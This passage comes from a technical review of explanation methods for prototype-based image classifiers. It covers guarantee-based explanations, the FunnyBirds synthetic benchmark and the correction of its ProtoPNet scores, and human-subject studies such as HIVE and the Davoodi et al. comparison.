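$$\forall x:\quad \phi_{\mathcal{E}}\big(f(x),f(v)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \kappa(x)=c$$

Every image that fits the explanation must receive the same prediction. Listing all the similarities always meets this requirement, so Soria and colleagues look for subset-minimal explanations, which no longer meet it if any similarity is left out.

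They show with two penguin species why ProtoPNet's usual display can fall short. The model has five prototypes, with these weights and activations:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, first image | Activation, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
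| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. A display of the top match would show the royal beak with a similarity of 8, which implies that no other prototype scored higher. The second image fits that explanation equally well but scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the same explanation is consistent with two different predictions.

Adding the next match to the display fixes this. Suppose the display also shows the emperor neck patch with an activation of 3, so that every prototype not shown has an activation of at most 3. The two known activations give royal a lead of 80 − 30, or 50 points. In the worst case, the emperor beak and the shared back-and-belly prototype both reach 3, which reduces the lead by 30 and 6 points, and the royal crest contributes nothing. Royal still wins by 14 points, so the two displayed prototypes guarantee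 the prediction. The second prototype is evidence for emperor, and it belongs in the explanation because it shows how weak that evidence was. A display of only the winning species' prototypes would leave this out.

This method adds prototypes in order of activation until the prediction is certain. Two others use the geometry of the feature space. If two prototypes are 5 units apart and a feature vector is 1 unit from one of them, it is between 4 and 6 units from the other, by the triangle inequality. If its distances from two prototypes are known, it lies where two spheres meet, which further narrows its possible distance from a third prototype. These methods list pairs of a grid location and a prototype, so even a short explanation needs at least one pair for every location.

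### Comparing architectures in 2026

The original method required ordinary distances between vectors. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended it to models that compare directions, use probability distributions as prototypes, or make the similarities at each location add up to 1, as PIP-Net does. They then calculated explanations for trained models on CUB, Oxford Flowers and Oxford-IIIT Pet.

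The table gives the average and standard deviation of the number of prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction when the method adds them in order of activation. The Gaussian model represents each prototype as a distribution instead of a point. ProtoPool is missing for flowers because the researchers could not train it successfully on that dataset.

| Model | Accuracy on CUB | Prototypes needed, CUB | Prototypes needed, flowers |
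|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | **18 ± 38** | **135 ± 29** |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 | 295 ± 166 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 | – |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 | 257 ± 237 |
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 | 199 ± 254 |

ProtoPNet needs 314 prototypes on average to rule out every other bird species, while its displays typically show ten or fewer. The short display may still give the main reasons for a prediction, but it contains far too few prototypes to prove that those reasons were sufficient. For PIP-Net, TesNet and the Gaussian model on CUB, the standard deviation of the number needed is more than twice the average, so most photographs must need fewer prototypes than the average and a few need a great many.

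Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its final layer, which has no negative weights and sets most weights to zero. A prototype with zero weight for a species cannot affect that species' score, and no activation can exceed 1, so the calculation can rule out other species sooner. A variant that uses these zero weights cut PIP-Net's explanations to 103 prototypes for flowers and 30 for pets. Soria and colleagues report that PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on all three datasets, but the result for pets is doubtful because TesNet needed 4.4 per cent of its prototypes, which would be about 16, fewer than PIP-Net's 30, if it has ten per breed.

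The order of the other models also changes with the dataset. TesNet is second on CUB and last on flowers, and ProtoPNet is the reverse. A single dataset is not enough to rank architectures by this measure.

The geometric methods were often impractical. On CUB, the sphere method took an average of 41 minutes per explanation for ProtoPNet and produced 1,349 pairs. Both geometric methods exceeded the time limit for TesNet and the Gaussian model.

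Soria and colleagues warn that raw sizes depend on features such as the dimensions of the grid, and that removing redundant prototypes would shorten all the explanations. They prefer relative size, which divides the length of an explanation by the longest one possible. Relative size makes different methods look comparable, but it can hide how much a user would have to read. For PIP-Net on flowers, one method needs 103 prototypes, or 13.5 per cent of its maximum. Another needs 250 pairs, which is only 0.2 per cent of its far larger maximum. The second explanation is more than twice as long, but its relative size is almost 70 times smaller. Adding useless prototypes to a model could also improve the relative size of its explanations.

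The absolute numbers probably overstate how many prototypes a guarantee requires. The calculation allows each unlisted activation to take any value within its limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce. In the penguin example, it allows for a bird with a clear royal beak and no trace of a royal crest. If real images never produce such combinations, fewer prototypes might be enough, but proving that would require knowing which feature grids real photographs can produce.

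The guarantee also covers only the activations. Soria and colleagues argue that an explanation of this kind cannot mislead, because every image that fits it must receive the same prediction. But users cannot read a feature vector, so they need a picture of where the royal beak scored 8. If the software draws that picture by enlarging the activation map, the box may be in the wrong place even though the proof holds for the score.

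## Removing body parts from synthetic birds to compare kinds of explanation

Most of the tests described so far work for only one kind of explanation. A deletion score needs a ranking of pixels, which ProtoPNet's boxes don't provide, and a consistency score needs prototypes, which a heatmap doesn't have. Therefore, a developer choosing between a black box with Grad-CAM and a part-prototype network can't compare their scores directly.

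Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a benchmark for comparing kinds of explanation. They render cartoon-like birds from a fixed stock of body parts, so they can remove a beak or tail and see how much the classifier depended on it. They also convert every explanation into the same format, an importance for each body part.

### Fifty species from 26 parts

Every bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings, attached to the same neutral body. Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which makes 2,592 combinations. They chose 50 of these at random as their species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4 per cent of the test birds.

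To remove a part, the software renders the same scene again without it, which gives a clean image of an incomplete bird with no black patch or blur. The classifier has also seen incomplete birds in training, where half of the images lose between zero and five random parts. Removing a part therefore avoids the out-of-distribution problem that affects masked photographs. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of those species count as equally correct during training. Hesse and colleagues also confirmed that a classifier can do no better than guess when all five parts are missing, so the backgrounds carry no information about the species.

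### Interface functions

The benchmark uses two interface functions, which convert an explanation into statements about parts. The first, $\mathrm{PI}$, gives each part an importance. For a heatmap, this is the sum of the attributions inside the part's outline. For ProtoPNet, each prototype of the species fills its box with its similarity multiplied by its weight, and $\mathrm{PI}$ adds up these values for each part.

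The second function, $P$, gives the set of important parts. In a heatmap, a part is important if it holds more than *t* per cent of the total attribution. In ProtoPNet, a part is important if the boxes cover at least *t* per cent of its pixels. Suppose a heatmap puts 40 per cent of its attribution on the tail, 30 on the wings, 12 on the beak, 5 on the feet, 3 on the eyes and the rest elsewhere. The tail, wings and beak are important if *t* is 10, but only the tail and wings are if *t* is 20. The evaluation automatically sets *t* to the value that best balances marking too few parts against marking too many.

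### Completeness

Four of the benchmark's six protocols test whether an explanation marks the right set of parts.

The controlled synthetic data check uses the fact that the species' recipes are known. If only one species combines a certain tail with certain wings, those two parts are sufficient to identify it. Let $S_1, S_2, \dots$ be all the sufficient sets for the species in image $x$. The check finds the one that the explanation covers best:

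$$\mathrm{CSDC}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_i\frac{|P(x)\cap S_i|}{|S_i|}\Big]$$

If the tail and wings are the only sufficient set of parts and the explanation marks the tail and beak, the explanation scores 1/2. The check excludes birds that the model misclassifies.

The preservation check removes every part except the important ones and counts how often the predicted species $f$ stays the same. The deletion check removes the important parts and counts how often the prediction changes:

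$$\mathrm{PC}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x_{P})=f(x)\big],\qquad \mathrm{DC}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x_{\setminus P})\ne f(x)\big]$$

Here $x_P$ is the bird with only the important parts, $x_{\setminus P}$ is the bird without them, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

An explanation that marks all five parts would do almost perfectly on these three checks. The distractibility score penalises it. Let $U(x)$ be the parts and background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5 per cent. Then

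$$\mathrm{D}=1-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{|P(x)\cap U(x)|}{|U(x)|}\Big]$$

If the eyes, the feet and a background object are unimportant to the model and the explanation marks only the eyes among them, the image gets a distractibility score of 2/3. A higher score is better, despite the name. The completeness score is the average of distractibility and the mean of the other three checks.

### Correctness and contrastivity

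The single deletion protocol measures correctness, the Co-12 term for faithfulness. It removes one part at a time, records the drop in the class score, and compares the ranking of the drops with the ranking of the importances. With $\Delta(x)$ as the list of five drops and $\rho$ as Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac12+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\rho\big(\mathrm{PI}(x),\,\Delta(x)\big)\big]$$

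Suppose that removing the wings, tail, beak, feet and eyes lowers the score by 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1, and that a heatmap gives them importances of 30, 35, 20, 10 and 5. The heatmap has the wings and tail the wrong way round. Each of the two is one rank off, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 2}{5\,(5^2-1)}=0.9$$

The image scores 0.95. If the heatmap had instead swapped the ranks of the most important part (the wings) and the least important (the eyes), the correlation would be −0.6 and the score 0.2. A heatmap whose importances are unrelated to the true ranking would score 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

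The target sensitivity protocol measures contrastivity. It picks two other species, *a* and *b*, that each share exactly two parts with the bird in the image. For example, *a* might share its beak and wings, and *b* its tail and feet. The beak and wings should then be more important in the explanation of the score for *a* than in that for *b*, and the tail and feet more important in the explanation for *b*. If $I(s,k)$ is the total importance of the parts shared with species *s* in the explanation for species *k*,

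$$\mathrm{TS}=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big(\big[I(a,a)>I(a,b)\big]+\big[I(b,b)>I(b,a)\big]\Big)$$

The protocol uses only images in which the model depends on the expected parts. Random importances score 0.5 on average. A method that produces the same map for every species scores 0, because both comparisons are ties, which count as failures. The protocol is especially relevant to fine-grained classification, where a user usually wants to know why the model chose one species over a similar one.

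### Scores for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a classifier and an explanation method. The overall score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. The table shows a selection of the results, including ProtoPNet's original scores, which later turned out to be wrong.

| Classifier | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
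|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built in | 0.93 | 0.76 | **0.99** | **0.90** |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer | LRP adapted to transformers | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated Gradients | **0.95** | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| B-cos (modified ResNet-50) | Built in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
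| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | **0.79** | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50) | Built in, original scores | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet has the highest overall score. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it leads because it scores small squares of the image separately and adds up the results, so a heatmap can show its computation almost directly.

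B-cos, a network designed so that its weights align with the important parts of the input, scores higher than any other method on a ResNet-50. But its lead over Integrated Gradients is only 0.01, which is weak evidence that it is better, because the overall score changed by between 0.003 and 0.039 in the repeated training runs that Hesse and colleagues report. B-cos was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 (96 against 100 per cent), and 13 per cent of background objects noticeably affected its class scores.

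The choice of classifier affects scores about as much as the choice of explanation method. Grad-CAM scores 0.86 on VGG-16, 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on the vision transformer. All six methods tested on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50 score higher on VGG-16. A ranking of methods on one classifier may therefore not hold on another.

Correctness is the weakest of the three dimensions for most combinations. The highest score, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, scores 0.51 on the vision transformer, almost exactly the baseline. The heatmaps generally cover the important parts but rank them poorly.

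Some overall scores are low because the benchmark counts undefined metrics as zero. LIME, as the benchmark uses it, marks regions as important or unimportant without ranking them, so its correctness and contrastivity are undefined. With zeros for both, LIME has an overall score of about 0.3, even though its completeness is between 0.86 and 0.91. Attention rollout also gets a zero for contrastivity because it can't explain a particular class.

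### An error in ProtoPNet's scores

Hesse and colleagues concluded that ProtoPNet was poor on correctness and contrastivity. They attributed this to its poor localisation and to its matches, which people in earlier research had found unconvincing. But a correctness score of 0.24 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52. ProtoPNet's importances would have to tend to be low where the true ones are high, whereas poor localisation alone should lower the score only to about 0.5.

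Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, report a critical error in the published code. Correcting it raised the single deletion score from 0.24 to 0.75. The two values sum to almost 1, as they would if the faulty code had reversed the ranking.

Opłatek and colleagues also objected to judging ProtoPNet by boxes when other methods were judged by their heatmaps. In one of their examples, the box of a single prototype covers nearly the whole bird, so the eyes get an importance of 333 even though the prototype's activation map gives them none. They instead multiply each prototype's activation map by the prototype's weight and add up the weighted maps. The table shows both changes. The overall scores in the last two columns are calculated from the other rows using the benchmark's formula.

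| Protocol | Original code, boxes | Corrected code, boxes | Corrected code, summed maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Single deletion (correctness) | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity (contrastivity) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
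| Overall | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The conclusion about correctness is therefore wrong. ProtoPNet's corrected score is higher than that of any other method on a ResNet-50 with boxes, and higher than all 24 original results with summed maps. The conclusion about contrastivity still holds, since 0.56 and 0.64 are not far above the 0.5 that random importances would get. Overall, ProtoPNet moves from well below Grad-CAM on the same backbone to level with it or slightly above.

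The good result for correctness may not extend to other backbones. Opłatek and colleagues wrote their own version of the test before the official code was available, and trained their own models. With summed maps, correctness was 0.73 on ResNet-50 but only 0.48 on VGG-19 and 0.49 on DenseNet-169, no better than random importances. Contrastivity was lowest on ResNet-50, at 0.50, compared with 0.80 on VGG-19 and 0.67 on DenseNet-169.

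*ProtoQuant* still used the old figure in 2026, reporting an overall score of 0.48 for ProtoPNet and 0.73 for its own model, although two of its authors had co-written the correction. Its lead of 0.25 shrinks to 0.04 against ProtoPNet's corrected score with boxes and disappears against the one with summed maps.

### What the matched patches contain

The correction does not cover a separate check of whether ProtoPNet's matches make sense to a person. Hesse and colleagues compared 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had highlighted in test images with the patches of their prototypes. They assumed that a beak and a wing don't look alike to most people, so a match between patches that share no body part can't be helpful. That assumption is reasonable for the synthetic birds, though debatable for real ones.

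Only 510 of the 1,000 patches shared a part with their prototype. Another 263 touched none of the five parts that distinguish species, and the other 227 touched only parts that their prototype did not. Of all the patches, 18.5 per cent contained four or five of the five parts. A patch that large will share a part with almost any prototype, so up to 185 of the 510 matches may be uninformative.

These results are compatible with the high corrected score for correctness, because single deletion adds up all the prototypes of a species and tests whether the total ranks the parts correctly. The total can be accurate even if half of the individual comparisons make no sense to a person. Some of the mismatches may come from how the software draws the patches, as Xu-Darme and colleagues found for real photographs.

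The same approach can also test counterfactual visual explanations, which compare the image with one of another species and highlight the regions that would have to be swapped to change the prediction. Hesse and colleagues counted swaps between different body parts, such as an eye for a neck. Even when the two birds had the same pose and differed in only one part, the method produced an average of 1.65 such swaps. The average rose to 2.75 when the birds differed in about four parts.

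### Newer prototype models

ProtoPNet was the only prototype model in the 2023 comparison. In 2025, Turbé and colleagues used the benchmark to test three more and their own, ProtoFM. ProtoFM uses DINOv2 as a frozen backbone and trains only the about one million parameters that assign patches to prototypes and score the classes.

They needed a new interface function, because ProtoFM assigns every patch partly to each prototype instead of drawing boxes. Let $A_{i,n}$ be the strength with which patch *i* belongs to prototype *n*, $h_n$ the prototype's activation for the whole image and $W_{d,n}$ its weight for species *d*. The importance of patch *i* is

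$$\mathrm{PI}_{i,d}=\sum_n W_{d,n}\,h_n\,\frac{A_{i,n}}{\sum_j A_{j,n}}$$

Each prototype's contribution to the class score is divided among the patches in proportion to how strongly each patch belongs to that prototype. The patch importances therefore add up to the class score, unlike those from the boxes or the summed maps.

Turbé and colleagues also adapted the consistency and stability scores of Huang and colleagues, which count the keypoints in a fixed-size box. FunnyBirds has an exact outline for every part, so their version doesn't need a box. A prototype marks a part if its assignment, multiplied by its contribution to the class score, exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside the outline.

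In the table, "three checks" is the mean of the first three completeness protocols. The overall score is the benchmark's mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Three checks | Distractibility | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.29 | **0.93** | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.40 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
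| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| ProtoViT | 0.95 | 0.40 | **0.75** | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| ProtoFM | **0.96** | 0.92 | 0.72 | **0.99** | **0.88** | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Turbé and colleagues report an overall score of 0.92 for ProtoFM and say that it outperforms all 24 of the original combinations. However, their average also includes accuracy and background independence, the share of background objects whose removal hardly affects the class score. Most models score close to 1 on both. Under the original formula, ProtoFM scores 0.88 and BagNet 0.90, a gap small enough that a second training run could reverse it.

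The results show that not all prototype models have weak contrastivity. ProtoFM matches BagNet's score of 0.99, and ProtoViT also does well. Correctness ranges from 0.52 to 0.75, about the same as for heatmaps. ProtoFM's lead over the other prototype models may come partly from DINOv2, so it is unclear how much comes from its design.

PIP-Net rarely marks an unimportant body part, but it marks too few of the important ones, so keeping only the marked parts preserves the prediction in just 22 per cent of cases. ProtoViT marks nearly every part, including most of the unimportant ones.

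Turbé and colleagues interpret PIP-Net's contrastivity of zero as a failure to highlight the features that distinguish one species from another. This score means that, in practically every comparison, a pair of parts was no more important in the explanation for its own species than in the explanation for the other. The pair may have been equally important in both, as it would be if PIP-Net produced the same map for both species, or it may have been more important in the explanation for the wrong species.

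ProtoViT's consistency of zero also has two possible explanations. One is that its prototypes move between body parts, as Turbé and colleagues observed. The other is that many prototypes contribute too little to reach the fixed threshold of 0.1, which can happen when hundreds of them share a class score. A prototype that never reaches the threshold would not mark any part, so it would fail the consistency test and pass the stability test, which is the combination in the table.

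Consistency also has little effect on the overall score. When Turbé and colleagues removed the training objective that ties ProtoFM's prototypes to the backbone's features, consistency fell from 0.65 to 0.37, but their overall score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. A developer who wants prototypes with a fixed meaning therefore has to check consistency separately.

### How much depends on the conversion

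Hesse and colleagues warn that comparing different types of explanation is not entirely fair and that each type may have no single correct interface function. They also doubt that one overall score can properly compare methods. ProtoPNet's results support the warning, since replacing boxes with summed maps raised its overall score by 0.05 without changing the model. That increase is four or five times B-cos's lead over Integrated Gradients.

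The choice of conversion depends on what the score is meant to measure. ProtoPNet displays both a heatmap and a box, and a user may attend to either. The summed maps are better for measuring what the model computed because they are more precise, though they still rely on enlarging a coarse grid. But a box that covers the whole bird is a fault in what the user sees, and it should lower the score if the aim is to measure what a user would conclude from the display.

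The conversion to part importances can also favour heatmaps that contain no information. Because $\mathrm{PI}$ adds up the attributions inside each part, a uniform heatmap ranks the parts by size. If a network relies more on large wings than on small eyes, that heatmap would get a good correctness score. Comparing each method with a uniform heatmap would show how much of its score comes from size alone.

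Some explanations don't fit the FunnyBirds format. *ConEx* (2026), which uses FunnyBirds to test heatmaps built from named concepts, leaves a related method, Visual-TCAV, out of its faithfulness comparison. Visual-TCAV produces a map for one concept at a time, and no single concept is expected to account for the whole prediction.

### Removing one part at a time

Single deletion treats the drop in the model's output after removing a part as that part's true importance. This works if the model processes each part separately and adds up the results. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not work this way, but point out that most heatmaps rely on the same simplification.

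The assumption is doubtful for these birds because their parts are highly redundant. If the 50 species are a random draw from the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, a species has the same tail and wings as 0.9 others on average. It has the same tail, wings and beak as only 0.2 others, so these three parts are usually enough to identify a bird. Removing a single part therefore rarely changes the right answer. Without its tail, a bird matches an average of 0.15 other species, and without its eyes, 0.04.

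A perfect classifier could therefore remain completely confident when a bird is missing any one part, and the raw score for its species may fall only slightly. The protocol would then rank five small drops, whose order might depend on details of training that a short explanation shouldn't be expected to capture. If two parts can substitute for each other, removing one part at a time would also make both seem unimportant.

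The reference ranking may therefore be unreliable, which is another possible reason for the low correctness scores. Hesse and colleagues suggest that current methods are bad at ranking parts, or that a heatmap is too simple to describe the model. Removing every combination of parts would help to distinguish between these possibilities, and with five parts it takes only 32 images per bird.

### From rendered birds to photographs

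Hesse and colleagues compare their benchmark to a controlled laboratory experiment and recommend using it alongside tests on real photographs. They also tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts, but left them out because the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed.

They argue that their findings seem to carry over to real data because several agree with earlier research. ProtoPNet weakens this argument, because its low correctness score also agreed with earlier research but came from a coding error.

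All of PIP-Net's prototypes are consistent on FunnyBirds, but Carretero and colleagues list its consistency on CUB as only 49.8 per cent. The two tests define a marked part differently, which may explain some of the gap. The synthetic birds are also easier, because each tail is one of nine designs, whereas the tails of real birds look different depending on age, sex, posture and light.

Two FunnyBirds species also usually differ in several parts, each with a distinct shape or colour, whereas two real sparrow species may differ only in a pale ring around the eye. Removing a sparrow's whole eye would show that the eye region matters, but not whether the classifier relied on the ring, the iris or the surrounding feathers. The backgrounds in FunnyBirds are unrelated to the species, so the benchmark can't test whether an explanation would reveal a shortcut such as identifying a woodpecker by the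 tree trunk.

Training on incomplete birds makes the removals fair, but it also makes the classifier unusual. A network trained on CUB rarely has to classify a bird without a beak, so it may rely heavily on one part, while a network trained on FunnyBirds has learned to use whatever parts remain. An explanation method that does well on the FunnyBirds network may do worse on the CUB network.

Researchers can close some of these gaps by rendering new data. Hesse and colleagues published their rendering code, so others could create species that differ in a single small mark or appear against informative backgrounds. *FunnyNodules* (2025) takes a similar approach to medical images, with a customisable dataset for testing the correctness and contrastivity of explanations, including those of prototype models.

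## Tests with people

An explanation can score well on every automatic measure and still be useless to a birdwatcher, so researchers have to test it with people. They can show participants a prototype beside the image region it matched and ask whether the two look alike, or ask them which of a classifier's predictions are right. They can also compare the decisions of people who have the explanation with those of people who don't. Only this comparison shows that an explanation helps, because participants who beat random guessing might have done as well without it.

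People can also recognise things that no annotator labelled. Turbé and colleagues checked 50 random samples for each prototype of ProtoFM and found that one prototype marked human beings, which no bird keypoint covers, in 82 per cent of its samples.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of 50 people each, with all 950 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk. They compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM and BagNet with explanations from two part-prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They tested all four methods on classifiers trained on CUB, and also tested the heatmaps on classifiers trained on ImageNet. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

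The researchers also simplified the prototype explanations. ProtoTree's tree has 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matched patches without most of the technical detail. The results therefore apply to simpler explanations than the models produce.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The table shows the share of predictions on CUB that they believed were right.

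| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. No group judged the predictions without explanations, because with the names hidden they would have had no basis for judging. It is therefore unclear whether the explanations created the trust or people simply tend to believe a computer's answer. The last column is less affected by this problem, since a general tendency to agree raises both percentages.

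In the distinction task, participants saw four possible classes, each with its explanation, and had to choose the right one, so random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. When the classifier had named the right species, participants chose it in 71.2 per cent of cases with Grad-CAM, 54.5 with ProtoPNet, 45.6 with BagNet and 33.8 with ProtoTree. When the classifier was wrong, the figure fell to 26.4 per cent with Grad-CAM and 32.0 with BagNet.

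Participants in the same studies were also asked which species the classifier had chosen, and their answers help to explain the fall. Those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 53.6 per cent of the time even when the classifier had chosen the wrong species. Evidently they could tell from the heatmaps what the classifier had chosen, but not that the choice was wrong. When the classifier is right, both questions have the same answer, so much of the 71.2 per cent may come from participants recognising the classifier's choice.

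Newer prototype methods have had similar tests. In *EPIC* (2025), participants saw the explanations for the two most activated classes and picked the correct one more often than chance on both CUB and ImageNet. *ProDG* (2026) reports lower accuracy on CUB than on ImageNet in its test, as expected given how similar the species in CUB are. Above-chance accuracy shows that the explanations carry some information about the class, but not that they improve on the photograph and the predicted name alone.

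### Whether people see the similarity

ProtoPNet's explanation depends on the user agreeing that the matched image parts, such as two heads, look alike. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the similarity of each match and compared the ratings with the model's scores. For ProtoTree, they found practically no correlation (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they compared ranks, so a negative correlation would mean agreement. The correlations were −0.25 and −0.52. Neither was statistically significant, but the reported p-values correspond to only ten data points, too few to rule out substantial agreement at −0.52. The evidence that people and the model judge similarity differently is therefore much stronger for ProtoTree.

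Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE on several grounds. It covered only two part-prototype methods, on a single dataset. It used fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each step on the scale means. It evaluated prototypes by species, although nothing indicated that the participants knew the 200 species. Its rectangles could also include parts of the bird that the prototype had not responded to.

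The objection about species is only partly fair. Kim and colleagues chose birds because most participants would not know them, which kept prior knowledge out of the answers. They acknowledge that their results therefore provide little evidence about ornithologists.

Davoodi and colleagues asked people to choose between two options instead of giving ratings, and they outlined activations above 70 per cent instead of using the rectangles. They tested six part-prototype methods, including SPARROW, a ProtoPNet variant trained for more distinct and narrowly defined prototypes. They also tested ACE, which groups image segments into concepts without learning to classify. The images came from CUB, Stanford Cars and seven ImageNet categories of cats, dogs and their relatives.

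The three metrics assess the prototype, the match and the decision. For the prototype, participants judged whether the highlighted patch contained only identifying parts of the subject. For the match, they judged whether the prototype and the activated region showed the same concept. For both questions, participants could also answer "both" or "none", so the table gives the share of prototypes and matches they found acceptable. For the decision, they guessed which class the model had chosen. The results combine the three datasets.

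| Method | Prototype acceptable | Match acceptable | Decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | **95.2%** | **43.0%** | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | **96.0%** |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People accepted fewer than half of each method's matches. This fits the automatic check on synthetic birds, where about half of ProtoPNet's matches shared no body part. Small differences between methods mean little, because the acceptance rate also depended on which other method's match appeared alongside. For ProtoPNet, it ranged from 31 to 49 per cent.

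The results for ProtoTree show why prototypes and matches need separate tests. People found nine in ten of its prototypes clear but accepted only about a third of its matches. The low acceptance of matches fits ProtoTree's consistency scores, which were the lowest in Huang and colleagues' benchmark.

Davoodi and colleagues suggest that the matches are poor because a classifier only needs the photograph to be closer to the right class's prototype than to other classes' prototypes, which can be true even when the two hardly look alike. They trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of the seven ImageNet categories. It classified about 88 per cent of the images correctly, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

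### Guessing the decision from ten prototypes

Participants could have achieved the high scores in the last column without looking at a single picture. They saw the ten most activated prototypes, each with a class number and a confidence relative to the top match, and could find the answer by adding up the confidences for each class number. ProtoPNet's score of 96 per cent therefore shows that its final sum is easy to follow, but not that people understood the visual evidence going into it.

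The test also left out every image whose prediction changed when the model kept only its ten most activated prototypes. For ProtoPool on CUB, only 12 per cent of predictions stayed the same with ten prototypes, and only 39 per cent with 100 of its 202. Its score of 48.8 per cent therefore comes from the minority of images for which ten prototypes are enough to give the same prediction. Even these explanations were hard to follow, because participants saw three class numbers for each of ProtoPool's shared prototypes.

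### Deciding with and without an explanation

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included the control group that HIVE lacks. In the study, 320 lay people judged whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a photograph correctly, about half of them on Stanford Dogs and the rest on ImageNet. Everyone saw the predicted label and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, or the three most similar training images of the predicted class.

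On dog images, people without an explanation were right 61.7 per cent of the time, and people shown Grad-CAM were right 60.6 per cent of the time. A third group saw a heatmap of whatever stood out in the photograph, computed without the classifier, and also scored 61.7 per cent. Accuracy fell to 57.2 per cent with similar training images and to 56.7 per cent with extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the region that best preserves the model's confidence. Both results were significantly worse than no explanation, by between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations.

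A third of these photographs contained crafted noise that made the classifier fail. On ordinary dog photographs, with results weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur, people shown similar training images did best, at 82.9 per cent. A rule that accepted every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.5 reached 81.1 per cent, more than people shown heatmaps. The value of an explanation thus depended heavily on the mix of images.

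Results on birds were more encouraging. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested six conditions on CUB with about 60 people each. The most useful explanations came from CHM-Corr, a classifier that compares patches of the photograph with corresponding patches of training images and marks five of them with boxes. Its users were right 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent for users of a standard classifier without explanations, a gain of about half a standard deviation. The two groups judged different classifiers, so they also saw different predictions. In a cleaner comparison, which kept CHM-Corr's training images but hid the boxes, accuracy fell to 65.7 per cent.

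*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) varied which training images people saw. One group of 33 saw five images of the predicted species. Another group of 27 saw one image from each of the five most probable species, so they could compare the bird with its lookalikes. The table compares the two bird studies.

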